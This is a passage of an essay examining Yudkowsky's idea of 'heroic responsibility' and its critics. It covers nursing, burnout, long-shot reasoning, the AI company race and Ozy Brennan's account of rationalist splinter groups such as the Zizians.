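These limits are clear but easy to miss, because they are in different essays from the calls for effort. HPMOR's speech doesn't list things a hero mustn't do. Yudkowsky clearly doesn't think people should follow every rule. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, for example, he rejects the advice to spend ten years earning degrees so that scientists will listen to him. He seems to distinguish conventions like this from rules that protect other people. But readers have to decide for themselves which rules are which,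 and the biases that made the rules necessary also affect that judgement.

### The case for not waiting

Defenders of heroic responsibility point to people who took on problems that were nobody's job to solve. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s. He noticed that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. He worked out that people there were being forced at gunpoint to hand over the rubber, and his campaign to expose this helped end King Leopold's personal rule of the country. Another commenter mentions Oskar Schindler, a German factory owner who saved about 1,200 Jews.

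Yudkowsky is himself an example of heroic responsibility, since he worked on AI risk when hardly any experts took it seriously. If everyone had waited for a government or university to take charge, the field would have started years later.

People naturally illustrate heroic responsibility with examples that turned out well. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025) points out that Osama bin Laden also decided not to leave his cause to somebody else, and advises readers to check whether a goal is right before admiring someone's determination to reach it. A commenter on the EA Forum post *taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* writes that the idea's track record "seems quite bad", even leaving aside FTX, Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange. The commenter often thinks this way, but says it leads people to take on more than they can manage.

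Heroic responsibility tells people to rely less on others, so whether it does good or harm depends heavily on their own judgement. This makes it riskier to encourage than courage or intelligence, which few would discourage just because they are also useful to bad people. The argument from neglect was also stronger in 2008, when only a handful of people worked on AI risk. A newcomer in 2026 can often do more by joining an existing team.

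### Nurses and sidekicks

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, then an intensive care nurse, tested the idea against her own job in a 2014 LessWrong post. One of her patients, a 600-pound man with heart failure, was having more and more trouble breathing. His drugs weren't helping, and higher doses could have made his kidneys fail completely. She was with him for twelve hours a day and the doctor saw him for about five minutes, so she hoped to find a treatment the doctor had missed, but she couldn't. The doctor had good reasons for delaying a ventilator, which would probably have kept the man in hospital for months.

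A hospital works because many people each do a small part of the job and trust the others to do theirs. Dixon-Luinenburg predicted that if ordinary staff all took heroic responsibility, they would get in one another's way and nearly all would quit within a year. She decided not to recommend the idea to her colleagues, although it had affected her so much that she expected to leave nursing.

Defenders replied that a responsible nurse would take the hospital into account. She could tell the doctor, watch what happened and go to someone more senior if nothing changed. On this reading, Hermione was right to tell the teacher and wrong only to think that her duty ended there. This is good advice, but much milder than "always your fault".

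Yudkowsky defended the stronger idea in the discussion, using his partner's winter depression as an example. He doubted he would have filled their home with bright lights, or sent her to Chile for the winter, without his "strange concept of responsibility". But he added that nobody can make a heroic effort to save everyone.

A few months later, Dixon-Luinenburg argued in *The Importance of Sidekicks* (2015) that many people don't want to be the hero. She compared herself to Samwise, Frodo's helper in *The Lord of the Rings*. She had nearly left the community because people kept telling her to be more ambitious, and she suspected that this pressure drove away others like her. Yudkowsky apologised for any part he had played in this and wrote, "You need a lot of nonheroes per hero".

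Some readers worried that people who thought of themselves as sidekicks would let their heroes exploit them. A friend quoted in the essay partly answers this by pointing out that Sam isn't blindly loyal, since he stands up to Frodo and keeps the mission going when Frodo is ruining it.

### Guilt and burnout

In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, Holly Elmore, who leads the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, describes what heroic responsibility can feel like. She says she is often angry with herself for not persuading more people to stop building superintelligence. This feels like compassion and duty, but she calls it "a delusion of omnipotence" because she never had control over everyone's fate. She works more calmly when she remembers that the threat isn't her fault and that all she can do is the next right thing.

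A commenter on Wentworth's post found the idea of heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" when a friend was threatening suicide and telling him that he wasn't doing enough to help. He could leave the situation only by deciding that his friend's life was not his to fix. Someone replied that people can choose not to take on a responsibility. He answered that Harry's speech makes no such exception, and he is right if the speech is taken literally.

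Another commenter used the **Shapley value**, a way of dividing credit for a joint result, to separate what people should do from what they should blame themselves for. It averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose a rescue will save 100 people but needs two rescuers. Whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 100, so averaging over the two orders gives each credit for 50. Before the rescue, it is useful for each to think "100 lives depend on me", because then both will come. If one stays at home and the rescue fails, it would be wrong to blame each for 100 deaths, because the two shares would add up to 200 when only 100 lives were at stake.

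In *Replacing Guilt*, a series of blog essays from 2015 and 2016, Nate Soares tried to remove the guilt without lowering the ambition. He thinks people who work because they "should" tend to resent the work and then blame themselves for avoiding it. He asks them to find something they want to protect and to treat failures as information about what to change. He also recommends not letting one's mood depend on how bad the world is, and doing a task only as well as its purpose requires. Yudkowsky had similarly written in 2008 that there is nothing heroic about putting more effort into a problem than it needs.

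There is very little evidence on how often heroic responsibility causes burnout. The evidence comes from individual accounts, and people who found the idea helpful have less reason to write about its effect on their health. No survey seems to have compared burnout rates between people who believe in it and similar people who don't. The closest is CFAR's follow-up survey of its workshop participants, which measured happiness but didn't measure what people felt responsible for. Even a good survey would have to separate the effect of the idea from the effect of believing that AI may soon kill everyone, which would distress most people by itself.

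### Fooling oneself about long shots

Someone attempting the impossible has a strong motive to believe it can be done. Yudkowsky forbids talking oneself into a higher estimate, which he calls another way of running from the problem. But in the same essay he says he can't put a probability on his own chance of building a Friendly AI, and that someone in his position may be justified in not using probabilities at all. This exception is odd because he asks for probabilities nearly everywhere else.

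The chance of success matters because people could work on other things. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of saving 500 lives, or 450 on average, and a bolder one might save 10,000. The bolder project saves more on average only if its chance of success is above 4.5%. Someone who won't estimate that chance can't tell which to choose, and may pick the bolder project because it is more exciting.

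Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2022, in the post that treated human extinction as nearly certain. He criticised people who act as if a doomed plan will work because nothing else matters if it doesn't. They rarely stop at one convenient assumption. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, makes sense in only 0.8% of cases, and its supporters may be neglecting work that would help in the rest. In the comments, he warned against desperate plans that would do damage when they failed and ruin any better chances.

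### Whether the idea encouraged the race to superintelligence

In 2025 Wei Dai went beyond asking about the limits of heroic responsibility and argued on LessWrong that spreading the idea was itself irresponsible. Several companies were racing to build superintelligence without the public's consent, and each said or believed that it was trying to save the world. He thought heroic responsibility, or something like it, was contributing to this. The idea could also seem to justify OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's fight against the board that dismissed him in 2023. Boards, courts and the separation of powers exist because people are biased and some have bad values. A person who doesn't accept "someone else being in charge" as an excuse has less reason to respect these checks.

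Even well-meaning people can cause harm this way. Suppose 20 groups consider an action that would in fact be disastrous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If they had to agree by majority vote, the chance would be close to zero. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse".

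One defender replied that most heads of AI companies want power and are not taking responsibility for the world. This defender argued that people who care about a problem tend to stay with it for decades and turn down money or influence that doesn't help, while people who want power move to whatever is fashionable. Another defender said that Yudkowsky's ethical rules are part of the idea, so starting a company to join a doomed race is close to the opposite of what he recommends. The second defender also saw nothing special in a founder fighting his board, since founders do this in every industry.

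There is some evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But Altman was describing interest in the technology, not an ethic from HPMOR, and the companies also had commercial reasons to compete. Anthropic has publicly justified building advanced models by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. That is closer to what Dai describes, though people can reach the same conclusion without having read Yudkowsky.

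Dai's best reply was that Yudkowsky had once planned something similar. *Make an Extraordinary Effort* supports this, as Yudkowsky writes there that he tends to think in terms of a small, privately funded project building AI in a basement, because he can't rely on even 10% of people to act unusually. If Yudkowsky, who came up with heroic responsibility, thought a few people might have to decide the future for everyone, it isn't surprising that some founders think so too. The defenders may be right that these founders misunderstand the idea, but if ambitious people misunderstand it so easily, its limits should be stated alongside it.

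### The splinter groups

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with its more troubled groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups seem to have done no harm.

The worst case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after a blogger who wrote as Ziz. Brennan reports that they have been linked to six violent deaths. In November 2022, according to prosecutors, several of them attacked their landlord in California, and he shot one of them dead. Weeks later, someone shot the parents of another member in their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, someone killed the landlord, who was the main witness to the first attack. The man charged seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. The same month,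 as the journalist Ian Leslie recounts, a gun battle in Vermont killed a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group. When Brennan wrote, much of this rested on charges not yet decided in court.

Two other groups did serious harm without killing anyone. At **Leverage Research**, an independent organisation with its own theory of psychology, some teams spent up to ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. Several came to believe in demons, at first as a metaphor. Brennan's interviewees describe sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs at **Black Lotus**, a camp at the Burning Man festival.

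Brennan thinks the Sequences attract people to such groups by seeming to promise too much. Readers expect to learn a way of thinking that will solve their problems and give them a part in saving humanity. This especially appeals to those with the most serious problems, such as mental illness or homelessness. When the community turns out to be ordinary people, some look for a leader who still offers the promise. They have already learned to distrust the usual authorities, so they have fewer ways to notice that this leader is wrong.

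Brennan also blames two habits that rationalists admire: acting on all the implications of a belief, and pursuing goals in unusual ways, even if that means breaking rules. According to Brennan, the Zizians were violent because they believed a version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened. Yudkowsky argues against giving in to blackmail in his work on decision theory, but refusing to give in is very different from attacking the blackmailer.

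Brennan writes that the Sequences and HPMOR emphasise a lone hero facing an uncaring world, whereas actual work on AI risk involves paperwork and small changes to code. Members of the Zizians and Leverage felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. One interviewee said that when every action matters so much, a gunfight with the police can seem about as serious as an argument over the washing-up.

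But other groups shared these beliefs and turned out well. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house, and he used to get out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. The community helped him learn useful skills and become less depressed, and he now works as a programmer. Brennan found that groups with a practical project, where they could see whether they were succeeding, mostly stayed healthy, while those that spent their days discussing psychology and their own relationships often didn't. Even at Leverage, the team developing a cryptocurrency did better than those analysing one another.

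Records or direct testimony support the deaths and much of the abuse, but the essays' role in them is inferred. Brennan had unusual access, partly because the interviewees included former partners and friends, but those ties also make the account less independent. The Zizians have no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any explanation of them speculative. Nobody has compared the rate of abusive groups among rationalists with the rate in similar communities, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional". HPMOR probably had hundreds of thousands of readers, nearly all of whom have harmed nobody. The essays can't be enough to cause violence, though they may have given a few unstable people a reason to think their actions were exceptionally important.

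Brennan advises people to have friends outside the community and to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. Brennan also advises them to be more suspicious of a long, abstract argument if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable or that nothing else matters. Readers who applied this last advice consistently would also be more cautious about the case for AI risk, which is long and abstract and often ends with the claim that little else matters as much.

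Brennan suggests that the community as a whole should be honest about how few people will get jobs in AI safety, and should consider talking about "ethical injunctions", the things people shouldn't do even when they have a very good argument for doing them. Yudkowsky had published an essay with that title 17 years earlier. A member of the community still thought the subject needed raising, which suggests that readers remember his call to heroism better than the limits he put on it.
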